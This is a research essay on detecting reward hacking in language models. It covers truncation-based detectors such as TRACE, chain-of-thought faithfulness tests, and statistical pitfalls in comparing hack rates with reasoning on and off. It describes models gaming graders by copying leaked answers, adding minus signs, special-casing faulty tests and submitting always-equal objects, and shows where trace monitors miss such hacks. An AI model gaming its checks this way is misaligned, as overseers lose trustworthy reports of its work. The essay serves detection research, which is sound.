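Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, gave a 175-billion-parameter model eight sets of multiple-choice questions and asked it to think step by step. They collected 100 chains of thought per question, which averaged four sentences. They cut each chain before the first sentence and after every sentence, and at each cut they asked the model for the single most likely answer. They then recorded how often that answer matched the one the model gave after the whole chain.

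The area over the curve (AOC) of match rate against the share of the chain kept summarizes how much the answer depended on the text. An AOC of 0 means the model gave the same answer at every cut as it did with the full chain. In a companion test, the researchers put a mistake into one sentence, let the model continue from there, and calculated the same area.

| Questions | AOC, chain cut short | AOC, mistake added | Accuracy gain from chain of thought (points) |
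|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra) | 0.44 | 0.52 | 15.32 |
| LogiQA (logic) | 0.26 | 0.31 | 1.02 |
| MMLU (exams in 57 subjects) | 0.12 | 0.21 | 3.77 |
| HellaSwag (completing a text) | 0.12 | 0.23 | −4.69 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 0.11 | 0.20 | 4.38 |
| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | 0.07 | 0.15 | 2.71 |
| ARC Challenge (harder school science) | 0.05 | 0.11 | 2.28 |
| ARC Easy (easier school science) | 0.02 | 0.07 | 0.77 |

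The chain of thought changed the model's answer more than 60% of the time on algebra, but less than 10% of the time on the three science sets. How much the answers depended on the reasoning had little to do with how much the reasoning improved accuracy. On LogiQA, which has the second-highest AOC, the reasoning changed many answers but raised accuracy by only one point. Accuracy can stay the same even when many answers change, and so can a hack rate.

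Lanham and colleagues also compared models of different sizes, but only by removing the whole chain of thought. On seven of the eight sets, the 13-billion-parameter model changed its answer more often than the 175-billion-parameter one. On addition problems with 2 to 16 numbers, models were more likely to give the same answer with and without reasoning when they were larger or the sums were easier. The researchers suspected that a model relies less on its written reasoning when it can predict the answer without it.

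*Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy* (2024) applied the measure to three families of open models and warned that it may be confounded, because a larger model can hold in its weights knowledge that a smaller one has to write out. A matching early answer may then mean only that the question was easy for that model, a problem that also affects reward hacking tests.

### From the same answer to the same reward

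Wang and colleagues adapted early answering into a detector called TRACE (Truncated Reasoning AUC Evaluation). It assumes that exploiting a loophole usually takes less effort than doing the task, so a hacking model should be able to earn its reward early in the trace. TRACE scores individual responses, and it checks whether an early answer earns the proxy reward R̂ rather than whether it matches the final answer. This matters when the grader's rules are loose. If the grader accepts any negative number, a model might answer −3 at one cut and −22 at the next, and both would earn full reward even though the answers differ.

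For each math response, the researchers cut the trace at set percentages, closed the thinking block and sampled five answers at each cut. They then plotted the average proxy reward at each cut against the share of the trace kept. The TRACE score is the area under this curve (AUC).

If p is the fraction of the trace kept, the score is:

```
TRACE score = area under E[R̂ | first fraction p of the trace],  from p = 0 to p = 1
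```

Suppose that two responses to a math problem both end with the correct answer, and that the prompt leaked it. These are invented average rewards at six cuts:

| Share of trace kept | 0% | 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response A | 0.8 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Response B | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 1.0 |

Neighboring cuts are 0.2 apart, so the area between them is 0.2 times the mean of their two rewards. Adding these areas gives response A a score of 0.2 × (0.9 + 1 + 1 + 1 + 1) = 0.98 and response B a score of 0.2 × (0 + 0.1 + 0.2 + 0.3 + 0.7) = 0.26. The model could have gotten the reward for A with almost no reasoning, but it needed most of the trace for B.

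For code, TRACE normally uses the fraction of tests passed as the reward, which can make a model look suspicious when it isn't cheating. In the `is_prime` example, a function that doesn't exploit the tests passes four of the five, so a model that can write it without reasoning would score 0.8. If the reward required passing all five tests, the same response would score 0, and a high score would mean that the model was ready to special-case 7 early in its reasoning.

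### The threshold and the wrong hint

Wang and colleagues set the threshold for a high score at the same model's average TRACE score before reinforcement learning. At that stage, the model earns its rewards mostly on the easiest problems, so its average should reflect the effort that easy problems take. If the trained model scores above that average on harder problems, it is probably taking a shortcut. With an invented threshold of 0.4, TRACE would flag response A and pass response B.

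The threshold assumes that the model did not hack before training. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a model that already copies hints from its prompt would raise the threshold and make the detector less sensitive. They suggest setting the threshold instead from a small set of problems believed to contain no loopholes, or from a percentile of the scores. Current models would need something like this, since many exploit loopholes without special training.

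To check whether TRACE flagged the right responses, the researchers identified hacks separately. Where the prompt leaked the answer, they replaced it with a wrong answer and ran the model again. A model that had solved the problem itself should still get it right, so they counted a response as a hack if the model succeeded with the correct leaked answer and failed with the wrong one. Where the grader had a loophole, they removed it and graded the same response again.

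Wang and colleagues describe using a wrong hint as a stricter test than deleting the hint, but a wrong hint can also mislead a model that would have solved the problem without any hint. The test therefore identifies responses that follow the hint, including some where the model didn't need a hint.

### What TRACE detected

The researchers trained a Llama model and Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. The math loopholes were the leaked problem ID and the negative-number grader, and one coding loophole was the "else" grader. In the other coding environment, the prompt contained the correct program, along with instructions not to use it and to disclose any cheating. The researchers trained each model until it earned more reward than a copy trained without the loophole.

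The researchers compared TRACE with monitors that read the whole trace, using a 72-billion-parameter model for math and a 32-billion-parameter model for code. They scored each detector by F1, which combines the share of flagged responses that were hacks with the share of hacks that were flagged, and is 1 for a perfect detector. When a hacking 3-billion-parameter model was tested on math problems both with and without the leak, TRACE reached nearly 1.0, while the monitor leveled off at about 0.7. In code, TRACE held at 0.6 and the monitor stayed below 0.1. When only part of the math training data contained a loophole, TRACE still rose above 0.8.

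Some of these hacks are very hard to find by reading the reasoning. In one response, the model worked through an equation, concluded that n = 22, and then answered −22. The hack was the added minus sign, and the reasoning looked like ordinary, if flawed, mathematics. Truncation exposes this strategy because the forced answers are negative from the early cuts onward.

Other traces contain a visible clue. In one problem, the task was to find the largest number of carrots a horse could earn on a chessboard, and the leaked answer was 0. The model calculated a profit of 2 carrots, then concluded that the maximum was 0 because the horse would always pay more than it earned. The trace never mentions the leak, but its last step makes sense only if something other than the calculation supplied the answer.

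TRACE did less well when Wang, Pham and colleagues (2026), a team that includes its lead developer, retested it in *Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints*. Its F1 score was again about 60% in code, but it reached at most 53% in the early steps of math training. The original math evaluation started only once hacking had lifted the model's reward above that of the honest copy, whereas the retest also covered earlier stages. TRACE therefore seems to work best after a hack has become common, which makes it less useful for stopping hacks early.

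Wang and colleagues also used TRACE to look for a loophole without being told what it was. They sorted the responses into two clusters by score and asked a language model to compare them. The model identified the leaked problem ID from these clusters, but not from clusters based on a trace monitor's labels. The scores clearly separated the two groups, but the researchers had also told the language model in its prompt that hacking cases typically have hints at the beginning of the question, which narrowed the search.

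The results omit the 1.5-billion-parameter model that stopped writing a chain of thought in the "else" environment, because TRACE can't score an empty trace. This model is the study's clearest case of a hack that needs no written reasoning before the answer. Truncation studies should report how many traces are empty or nearly empty, since leaving them out removes the strongest examples of such hacks.

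### Hints that take some computing

In an appendix, Wang and colleagues made the leak harder to use. For example, the prompt might contain 3×3+3 instead of 12. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model with hints that gave the answer directly or required one, two or three calculation steps.

With the direct hint, the model earned almost the full reward within a few training steps. Each added calculation step delayed this, but the model eventually learned to exploit every version and ended with a reward close to 1.0. This supports TRACE's assumption that models take up a hack when it is easier than the task. However, the delay shows how quickly the model learned the hack during training, and is only weak evidence of whether the trained model needed to write out the calculation.

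The larger trace monitor could catch the model using the more complex hints but missed the direct one. The researchers observed that the model had to write out its working when the hint required computation. A stronger model could probably work out 3×3+3 in a single forward pass, so it may not need to write out the working.

Hints like these also show that TRACE can miss hacks that require written computation. An early cut removes the computation, so the forced answer fails. This would lower the TRACE score and make the hack look more like honest work. For complex loopholes, Wang and colleagues propose telling the model to wrap up its reasoning instead of answering at once, and treating a quick finish as a sign of low effort. That might catch more hacks, but it also lets the model write new reasoning after the cut, so the result no longer shows whether the prefix alone was enough to produce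 the answer.

### High scores without a hack

*Right Answer, Wrong Reasoning* (2026), a summary from MCML, the research center where two of TRACE's developers work, states that a model that can answer correctly early in its reasoning "likely relied on a shortcut". Whether this is true depends heavily on the task, because models can often answer correctly that early even when there is no loophole.

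Goodfire forced early answers from DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B on two multiple-choice exams. On MMLU, which mostly tests recall, the forced answers were highly accurate from the beginning of the trace. On GPQA-Diamond, which tests graduate-level science, accuracy started near chance and improved gradually as the models reasoned. A detector based only on early success would flag many MMLU responses, although the models had nothing to exploit.

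The same thing happens on other kinds of task. In *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026) forced an answer after every sentence of a trace in five open models. On 50% to 68% of multiple-choice questions, depending on the model and its effort setting, the answer never changed from the one given with no reasoning. The range was 8% to 31% for problems with numeric answers and 87% to 99% for choosing a software tool. In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026), the forced answer matched the model's usual reasoned answer on 67% of forecasting questions.

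TRACE's threshold offers some protection against mistaking easy questions for hacking, because the untrained model also finds those questions easy. An honest model might still cross the threshold by improving, but in Wang and colleagues' experiments, the scores of models trained without loopholes stayed flat, and one fell under a different training algorithm. Their math results are therefore more convincing than the general inference that early success means hacking.

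Multiple choice is a harder case, because a model can guess. A model that always picks B earns full reward at every cut when B is correct, so those responses score 1. Wang and colleagues say their method is meant for tasks that require exploration. They report that models they trained on multiple-choice questions and logic puzzles came to rely less on their reasoning, probably because the models were guessing from the available answers. They regard this as a form of hacking. In their retest, Wang, Pham and colleagues also treat guessing as a loophole, and TRACE's F1 score on law-school logic questions was about 60%. But an early correct answer looks the same whether the model guessed it, remembered it or worked it out in a forward pass.

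Overthinking can raise the score too, because TRACE measures progress as a percentage of the trace. Suppose a model needs 200 tokens to solve a problem honestly and earns no reward before then. If it stops at 400 tokens, it first earns the reward halfway through, and the score is about 0.5. If it instead uses another 1,800 tokens to check its work, it first earns the reward at 10% and the score is about 0.9, even though solving the problem took the same amount of reasoning.

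Percentages can be misleading, as Datta and colleagues' token counts show. When Qwen3-4B wrote search queries, 64.7% of its reasoning came after the last change of answer, compared with 42.6% on numeric problems. But this amounted to 148 tokens for the searches and 847 for the numeric problems. Wang and colleagues suggest, as future work, measuring how much training has raised a model's scores on clean problems and adjusting the threshold to match. Reporting the number of tokens before the first rewarded answer would also help, and the experiment already produces this number.

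### What a forced answer measures

Because the loophole stays in the prompt, a forced answer shows what the model can do with the prompt and the prefix together. *Self-Commitment Latency* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) says this explicitly and presents a version of TRACE that requires no grader. The researchers gave a small Qwen model 50 grade-school math problems, with and without a line stating the correct answer. They cut each trace every 30 tokens, sampled five short answers at each cut, and looked for the first cut at which at least four matched the model's own final answer.

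The median trace reached that point after 3.2% of its length with the hint and 72.7% without it. In a random pair of one trace with the hint and one without, the trace with the hint settled earlier about 88% of the time, counting ties as half. Easy problems often produced early answers in both conditions, and when the model failed to use the hint, its trace could look like ordinary reasoning. Shen and colleagues therefore treat an early answer as a reason to inspect a trace more closely, not as proof of hacking.

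The result shows that the answer was available early, as expected when the prompt states it. A model could copy the hint when forced to answer at 3% of the trace and still solve the problem when allowed to finish. The wrong-hint test can distinguish copying from solving. If the forced answers follow a wrong hint but the full trace ends with the correct answer, the model did not copy the hint in its final answer, although it could have.

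Forcing an answer may cause the hack. A model that has to answer in the middle of a calculation has no result yet, so a leaked answer may be its best option. In that case, the cut removes text and also makes the model more likely to hack. A low reward at an early cut is also hard to interpret, because the model may just handle the interruption badly. Goodfire found that in smaller models, forced answers did worse than predictions made from the model's internal activations, and suggests that the unnatural prompt may be the reason.

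Forced answers can also be unstable. Datta and colleagues found that forced answers often changed for a few sentences and then changed back. In Qwen3-4B, this happened about twice per trace on multiple-choice questions and more than three times on numeric problems. They therefore counted a change only if it lasted for several sentences. In a test for a reward hack, a single early success among five samples could be the same kind of noise.

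A reward that stays stable from an early cut onward doesn't show that the model needed no written reasoning, because even a short prefix may contain the decisive step. The cut at 0% is therefore the most informative test of whether a hack needs a chain of thought. If the reward is low at 0% and high at 10%, the experimenter should read the first tenth of the trace before concluding that the model had decided in advance.

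### Reasoning after the answer is already available

If a model earns the reward when its trace is cut off after the first 20%, that prefix was sufficient, given the prompt. The model may still have used the other 80% in the full run, because truncation only tests what happens when the later text is missing.

In Lanham and colleagues' second test, adding a mistake to the chain gave a higher AOC than cutting it short on all eight sets of questions (0.21 versus 0.12 on MMLU). The model would often have reached the same answer without the later sentences, but an error in them could still change its answer, so it was evidently reading them. The comparison is approximate because the model wrote a new continuation after each mistake but no further reasoning after a cut.

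In *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025) measured how much individual reasoning steps influence the model's answer. They slightly altered the numbers in a step and recorded how much the model's confidence in its original answer changed. They did this once with the earlier steps intact, to test whether the step was necessary, and once with the numbers in the earlier steps altered too, to test whether the step could support the answer without them. They call the average size of the two effects the step's True-Thinking Score.

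The two effects often differed for the same step. Some calculations hardly mattered while the earlier reasoning was intact but could restore the right answer when it was damaged. Truncation would make these backup steps look useless. Much of the text had little influence either way. On a set of competition math problems, about 35% of the steps written by Kimi-K2.6, a large open-weight model, scored 0.005 or less. But influential steps appeared throughout the traces and were more common toward the end, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that models generally decide early and then write filler.

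When Macar and colleagues moved traces into prompts without a hint, the later sentences usually added to the influence of the opening ones, which supports the same conclusion.

Later reasoning may also determine whether the model submits a reward hack. Suppose a model working on `is_prime` can special-case 7 from the first cut onward, and spends the rest of its trace considering whether the instruction to follow the specification forbids this. If it decides the special case is acceptable, the response gets a high TRACE score. The model didn't need the later reasoning to write the hack, but it would have submitted honest code if it had concluded otherwise.

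## Does an unchanged hack rate show that the hack is computed in the forward pass?

Suppose that a model hacks in 40% of runs with reasoning on and in 40% with it off. It is tempting to conclude that the network computes the hack inside the forward pass, and that the written reasoning only decorates it. That conclusion depends on five premises:

1. The two hack rates really are equal, and the experiment wasn't just too small to show a difference.
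2. With reasoning off, the model did no relevant work in writing anywhere else.
3. The model hacks on the same tasks in both conditions.
4. Turning reasoning off removes text but leaves the model's habits and inclinations as they were.
5. If the model can hack without written reasoning, it doesn't use that reasoning when it has it.

A careful experimenter can check the first three. The fourth is doubtful for models with separate thinking and non-thinking modes, and the fifth is false as a general rule.

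### Equal rates and small samples

At a hack rate of 40%, an experiment with 100 runs per condition leaves about 14 points of uncertainty either way. Finding 40 hacks in each condition is therefore compatible with reasoning adding 14 points to the hack rate or taking 14 away. The margin shrinks only with the square root of the number of runs, n:

```
95% margin on the difference = 1.96 × √(2 × 0.4 × 0.6 / n)

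n = 100      13.6 points
n = 500       6.1 points
n = 2,000     3.0 points
```

*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) studied whether fine-tuning changes how models are inclined to behave, and reported how large an effect each null result could have missed. One measure is the smallest symmetric range around zero that contains the 90% confidence interval. For 40 hacks in each set of 100 runs, that range is about 11 percentage points either way. Another is the smallest difference the experiment would detect 80% of the time, which here is about 19 percentage points. The experiment would therefore miss a fall from 40% to 21% about one time in five.

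Showing that two rates lie within 3 points of each other takes even more runs than estimating the difference to within 3 points, because a small chance error in the estimate pushes one end of the confidence interval past the limit. If the true rates are identical, an experimenter needs about 4,600 runs per condition for an 80% chance of showing this by Kaplan's first measure.

Using the same tasks in both conditions can make smaller differences detectable. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) distinguishes noise due to the choice of questions from noise due to a model answering the same question differently each time. On a coding benchmark with 164 problems, a simple comparison of two typical models needs a difference of about 11 points to be significant. Comparing the models problem by problem, and averaging many answers to each problem, lowers that threshold to between 2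 and 4 points.

Running the same prompt more times can't make up for having too few tasks. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues used 80 problems in each coding environment, but in the sales environment they ran one prompt 100 times for each result. Those 100 runs measure the hack rate for that set of emails quite well, but they are much weaker evidence of how the model would treat a different set.

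Large samples also don't remove systematic errors. Kaplan found that an unmodified model's scores varied by up to about 3 points between server instances, although the differences were marginal. To rule out a 3-point effect, an experimenter should therefore run both conditions on the same server instance.

Equal rates are also weak evidence when both are close to 0% or 100%. If a prompt makes a model hack in 99% of runs with reasoning off, turning reasoning on can raise the rate by at most one percentage point, even if reasoning strongly encourages the hack.

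### Written work in the answer

Turning reasoning off often shortens a model's written work without eliminating it. *Demystifying Hybrid Thinking* (2025) reports that Qwen3-8B wrote an average of 4,062 tokens per problem on a mathematics competition with thinking off, compared with 11,394 with thinking on. Agents can also reason in their notes, scripts and messages between commands.

Training can increase this hidden reasoning. Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Thinking Leakage in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, trained Qwen3-8B on math problems with thinking always off. Its replies grew from 2,700 to 7,200 tokens, and words such as "wait" and "hmm" became ten times as common. When the researchers amplified the weight changes from training, the model often wrote the marker that ends a thinking block, although it had never opened one. If a model learns a hack through this kind of training,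 its hack rate with reasoning off may depend heavily on reasoning that has moved into the reply.

Even an answer with no visible reasoning can involve many forward passes, so "computed in the forward pass" needs a more precise meaning. It could mean any of the following:

- The network works out the hack in a single pass and then writes it down.
- The network works it out over several passes, but the tokens it writes in the meantime carry none of the intermediate results.
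- The network works it out over several passes and uses the text of its answer as it goes.

A program written with reasoning off is compatible with all three possibilities, and the filler experiments show that the second does occur. Baherwani and colleagues call it invisible reasoning, meaning computation that affects the answer but leaves no interpretable trace in the output. Brauer and colleagues found that the benefit of filler grew with its length up to a point, then leveled off and declined. A long answer may therefore help a model compute a hack even if nothing in the answer reads like reasoning.

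### The same rate on different tasks

A model can hack at the same rate with reasoning on and off, but on completely different tasks. Suppose it hacks on 40 of 100 tasks with reasoning on and 40 with it off, and that each task has the same outcome on every attempt in each setting. If the same 40 tasks are hacked both times, reasoning never changes the outcome, but if the two sets don't overlap, it changes the outcome on 80 of the 100 tasks.

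Real models sample their tokens at random, which makes the overlap harder to interpret. The table shows the expected number of tasks on which the model hacks in both of two runs. In the last column, both runs had reasoning on, so it shows the overlap to expect when the experimenter changes nothing between runs.

| How the model behaves | One run with reasoning on, one with it off | Two runs with reasoning on |
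|---|---|---|
| Hacks on every task with a probability of 40%, in both conditions | 16 | 16 |
| Always hacks on the same 40 tasks, in both conditions | 40 | 40 |
| Always hacks on a certain 40 tasks with reasoning on, and on a random 40 with it off | 16 | 40 |
| Always hacks on a certain 40 tasks with reasoning on, and on 40 different ones with it off | 0 | 40 |

An overlap of 16 tasks could mean that reasoning makes no difference on any task, or that it changes the outcome on 48 tasks. A single run per condition can't distinguish these cases, so the experimenter has to run each task repeatedly under both conditions to estimate its hack rate in each.

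Fixing the random seed does not solve the problem. Bürger and colleagues point out that any change to the prompt slightly alters token probabilities, and one different token can change the rest of the response. The outcome may then change even if the model treated the altered part of the prompt as irrelevant. Two seeds can produce identical traces under one condition and opposite outcomes under the other. They therefore draw conclusions only about how often a model gives an answer, not about what influenced a particular response.

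Running each of 100 tasks 20 times would provide the 2,000 runs per condition needed for a 3-point margin. Twenty runs would estimate a typical task's hack rate only to within about 20 points, which is too rough to judge that task by itself. Across all 100 tasks, though, the runs would show fairly well whether the same tasks have high hack rates in both conditions.

An agent's hack rate on each task can stay the same when reasoning is turned off, even if its method changes. For example, it might special-case the faulty test with reasoning on and edit the test file with reasoning off.

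### One set of weights, two modes

Turning reasoning off can change what a model is inclined to do, as well as what it writes. Kaplan fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B on medical advice, three quarters of it subtly harmful, then asked it about unrelated matters, such as whether it would take options that gave it more resources or access than its task required. With reasoning on, the model declined these options about as often as a copy trained only on correct advice, and any difference was probably under 3 points. With reasoning off, the same model declined them 30 points less often than the copy.

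Kaplan didn't measure reward hacking, and his reasoning model was small. But the result shows that the same weights can have very different tendencies with thinking on and off. One of his explanations is that the fine-tuning examples contained no reasoning, so they mainly changed how the model behaved when it answered directly. Conversely, reinforcement learning with thinking on could teach a model a hack that appears mainly when it reasons.

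A model might hack 40% of the time both with and without chain of thought because it learned a separate habit for each mode. The average rates could plausibly match by coincidence, but it would be much less likely for the rates to match on each of 100 tasks. Comparing the rates task by task therefore gives some evidence about whether the two modes share a habit.

Studies of the network's activations confirm that the thinking and non-thinking modes differ internally. Zhu and colleagues found a small set of attention heads that keep Qwen3 in non-thinking mode by attending to the empty thinking block. In *Thinking Leakage*, Liu and Honavar (2026) computed the average difference between a model's activations in the two modes and added a multiple of it to the activations while thinking was off. Without any training, this closed roughly 70% of the accuracy gap between the modes on competition math.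 An empty thinking block thus acts partly as a signal that switches the network into a different state.

The modes are not independent either. Liu and Honavar studied nine models that had improved at math through training with thinking off. Reversing the models' shift toward the thinking mode removed between 42% and 79% of the improvement. A hack trained in one mode may also carry over to the other, though not necessarily in full, and the amount probably depends on the model and the training method.

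### Reasoning that the model uses but doesn't need

Even if an experiment satisfies the first four premises, the conclusion doesn't follow, because a model can use reasoning that it doesn't need. Bürger and colleagues give an example from medicine. When a model has a certain laboratory value, it always relies on it and always makes the right diagnosis. Without the value, it uses other evidence and is right half the time. The drop from 100% to 50% suggests that the value mattered in half the cases, although the model used it in all of them.

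If the other evidence were always enough, removing the laboratory value would have no measured effect, even though the model relied on that value every time.

Written reasoning can be redundant in the same way, as when a model follows a written plan to special-case 7 but would have special-cased it anyway. The hack rate can then be 40% both with and without the written reasoning, even though the plan produced every hack when it was present.

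Opposite effects can also cancel out. Suppose that the outcome on each of 100 tasks is fixed, that the model hacks on 40 of them with reasoning off, and that turning reasoning on prevents 15 of those hacks but causes 15 new ones:

| | Hacks with reasoning on | Honest with reasoning on | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hacks with reasoning off | 25 | 15 | 40 |
| Honest with reasoning off | 15 | 45 | 60 |
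| Total | 40 | 60 | 100 |

Reasoning changes the outcome on 30 tasks, but the hack rate stays at 40%. A larger experiment that measured only the average difference would miss these changes, because the average effect is zero. Comparing each task's outcomes across the conditions would reveal them.

The effects of reasoning could plausibly cancel out because traces contain reasoning both for and against hacking. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering* (2026), a judge labeled the parts of agents' reasoning that led toward a hack and the parts in which the model rejected one and chose to submit a failing solution. The labels don't prove that these passages changed what the agent did, but if some did, the change in hack rate when reasoning is removed shows only the difference between the number of hacks that reasoning caused and the number it prevented.

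### What an unchanged rate does establish

Despite these objections, the test still supports the more modest conclusion that the model can carry out the hack without a reasoning trace, and tends to do so at about the measured rate, on the tasks tested and in its non-thinking mode. This holds whether or not the rate is the same with reasoning on, so comparing the two rates adds less than it seems to.

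An unchanged hack rate shows that the model doesn't have to plan the hack in a thinking block, so safeguards can't rely on such a plan being there to read. It doesn't show that a trace written before the hack is a rationalization, or how the network arrives at the hack when there is no trace.

### Hidden planning and learned reflexes

If a model hacks without any relevant written reasoning, it may have planned the hack internally or produced it by learned reflex. Planning means that the network represents the hack before writing it, and that this representation shapes the text leading up to the hack. With a reflex, some feature of the situation triggers the hack directly.

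Hanna and Ameisen (2026) test for this distinction in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*. They count an internal representation of a later word as planning only if it causes the model to write both that word and a context that fits it. When Qwen3-14B completed "Someone who handles financial records is", features for "accountant" were active before the model wrote the article and caused it to write "an" instead of "a". When they switched those features off, the model chose the right article less often.

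The same test would distinguish a planned special case from a reflexive one. Many `is_prime` programs begin by returning True for a short list of small primes that includes 7, so a special case for 7 placed after that line would never run. If the model left 7 out of the list because it already represented the coming exception, that would be planning. A model acting on reflex might write the usual list and then add an exception that has no effect.

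Predicting the hack from the network's activations does not show that the model planned it. Hanna and Ameisen give the example of a model that always outputs 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. Its future tokens are easy to predict from its activations, but producing them takes no planning. Similarly, a detector might predict a special case only because it recognizes a prompt with a faulty test.

There is good evidence that models plan a few tokens ahead when they write code. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (Nainani, Watts et al., 2025) examined Gemma-2-2B as it wrote code to sort a list of pairs by their second element. When the model wrote a comma early in the sorting command, it already represented the "1" that it would need eight tokens later to select that element. When the researchers suppressed this representation, the model closed the bracket instead, and the program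 failed its test. On other tasks, and sometimes on neighboring tokens of the same program, Gemma improvised one token at a time.

Planning over longer distances seems rarer, at least in small models. Hanna and Ameisen found that Qwen3 models often identified a rhyme in advance but seldom built the line toward it, while earlier work found that Claude 3.5 Haiku built a whole line of verse toward its rhyme. Both studies used far weaker models than today's best, and Hanna and Ameisen found that planning improved with model size. Current models may therefore plan much further ahead, but these results can't show whether any of them could plan a many-step exploit internally.

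The simplest hacks are hard to study with these tests. Nainani and colleagues don't classify a case if the later token already appears in the prompt, because the model may just be attending to the prompt text. In `is_prime`, both the 7 and the False are in the prompt, so their method couldn't distinguish a planned special case from a copied one.

Some learned hacks seem to involve more than a reflex. Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026), in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, trained Qwen2.5-Coder-14B on programming problems with a flawed grader that accepted tricks such as an object that compares as equal to anything. At each stage of training, they showed the model a fixed set of solutions and asked whether each was correct, whether the grader would accept it, and how to exploit the grader. The model first got better at judging correctness, then at predicting the grader,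 and then at explaining exploits. All three abilities emerged before it hacked regularly.

Beigi and colleagues also found directions in the network's activations corresponding to these abilities. Removing them reduced hacking while mostly preserving coding accuracy, so the hacks apparently drew on internal information about the grader. But the model was writing a chain of thought during training, so the results don't show that this information could produce a hack without text. A model can also encode what a grader accepts without planning anything.

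### Motives behind the hack

Neither hidden planning nor a reflex would show that a model wants reward. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* describes two competing views of reinforcement learning, one in which a powerful AI learns to pursue reward for its own sake, and another in which reward "chisels" context-dependent patterns into the AI that don't have to be about reward.

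If training rewarded writing special cases to pass tests, a failing test might come to trigger that behavior by reflex, just as an open bracket triggers a closing one. A model with many such reflexes could hack often without representing reward at all. But a reflex is also compatible with a motive, because people do by habit what they once chose to do for a reason.

Hidden planning requires a goal, but the goal need not be reward. A model that plans to return False for 7 may only be trying to make a test pass, perhaps because it thinks the user wants that. The Alignment Forum post *clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* says that people often fail to separate reward hacking from the motives behind it. The motives it mentions include seeking reward, seeking apparent success, a "kludge" of several motivations, and scheming.

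One of Beigi and colleagues' examples shows how little a hack itself can reveal about what the model believed. At step 40 of training, the model submitted an object that compares as equal to anything and apparently believed that this was a correct solution. At step 140 it submitted the same kind of object but acknowledged that it did not solve the problem and that the tests would accept it anyway. Both submissions would count equally toward a hack rate, although only the later one looks like a knowing exploit. Even for that one, we can't tell whether the model valued the reward or had just learned what gets a submission accepted.

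To find evidence of a motive, researchers would have to change what earns the reward and see whether the model's behavior changes accordingly. Comparing hack rates with reasoning on and off doesn't test this.

### When the hack rate falls

Turning reasoning off can lower the hack rate even if the hack did not depend on written reasoning, because the model may lose skill, produce unusable output or make fewer attempts.

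Disabling or truncating the chain of thought may make a model less skilled, so that it attempts a hack but fails. For example, it may special-case the faulty test but fail another one. The experimenter should therefore count attempted hacks as well as successful ones.

Broken formatting alone can lower the measured hack rate. Suppose a model hacks in 40 of 100 runs with reasoning on and in 20 of 100 with it off, but 50 of the runs without reasoning contain no program the grader can execute. The model then hacked in 20 of 50 usable runs, which is still 40%. This adjusted rate isn't fully reliable either, because easy tasks may be overrepresented among the usable runs, and the model might hack less on them.

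The same problem can affect the runs with reasoning on. In Kaplan's main experiments, the fine-tuned models often reached their 8,000-token limit before answering. Even the version trained on correct advice did so at least once on 30% of the questions. Kaplan discarded these runs and asked again. A later experiment suggested that this had hidden part of the change, which seemed larger in the longest deliberations. In a study of reward hacking, discarding such runs could similarly bias the hack rate.

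The number of submissions can have an even larger effect. If each submission has an independent 20% chance of containing a hack, a model that submits three times will hack at least once in 49% of its runs. Turning reasoning off could lower that rate to 20% just by making the model stop after one submission.

After ruling out these explanations, the experimenter can conclude that written reasoning made the hack more likely. To conclude that the hack needed written reasoning, they also have to show that the model can't carry out the hack without it, even when told to.

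### When the hack rate rises

A higher hack rate without reasoning may mean that reasoning was suppressing the hack. In another of Kaplan's experiments on the same fine-tuned models, the gap between the model trained mostly on harmful advice and the copy trained on correct advice was 21 points with no reasoning and 5 points after 256 tokens of reasoning. He suggests that reasoning may allow the model's original safety training to take effect again. If reward hacking works the same way, a little reasoning could prevent hacks that the model would otherwise commit.

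Reasoning about the decision may explain only part of such an effect. When Kaplan replaced the model's reasoning with 256 tokens of dots, the gap fell from 23 points to 15, although the statistical evidence was weak. Dots can't remind a model of its instructions, but they might help by putting it partly into its thinking mode or by giving it more forward passes.

The hack rate can also rise without any loss of restraint, because turning reasoning off makes honest work harder. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) tested five models in games with planted loopholes and found that most of them hacked more as the games became more difficult. Suppose that a model always tries to solve a task honestly first, and hacks half the time when it gets stuck:

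| | Reasoning on | Reasoning off |
|---|---|---|
| Solves honestly | 70 | 30 |
| Gets stuck and hacks | 15 | 35 |
| Gets stuck and gives up | 15 | 35 |

The hack rate rises from 15% to 35%, although the model is no more willing to hack when stuck. Tasks that no honest program can pass, such as `is_prime` with its faulty test, partly avoid this problem because honest work fails in both conditions. For tasks that do have an honest solution, the experimenter should also report how often the model hacks after failing to solve the task.

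### The best case for the original inference

An unchanged hack rate is much stronger evidence that the hack is computed in the forward pass when the experiment is designed around the five premises. The answer should be a single letter, which leaves no room for comments or code. The researchers should use the same tasks in both conditions and compare the hack rate on each one. It also helps if they trained the loophole into the model themselves, because they then know what it learned and can compare it with a copy that never saw the loophole.

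In a hypothetical multiple-choice test, a disguised problem ID leaks a letter, and the grader rewards that letter whether or not it is correct. Researchers train a model on these questions and test it on new ones. They close the thinking block immediately and read each letter's probability from the next-token distribution, which removes sampling noise from the no-thinking condition. On every question, the model picks the leaked letter about as often as it does after a full trace. A copy trained without the leak picks it no more often than chance.

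The researchers could then be confident that the network finds and copies the leaked letter in one pass over the prompt when it has to answer at once. It probably does the same when it writes a trace. They know that training rewarded a one-step rule, and that the trained model follows this rule question by question while the untrained copy does not. If the model had also learned a second route through its written reasoning, it would be an odd coincidence for that route to give the same rate on every question.

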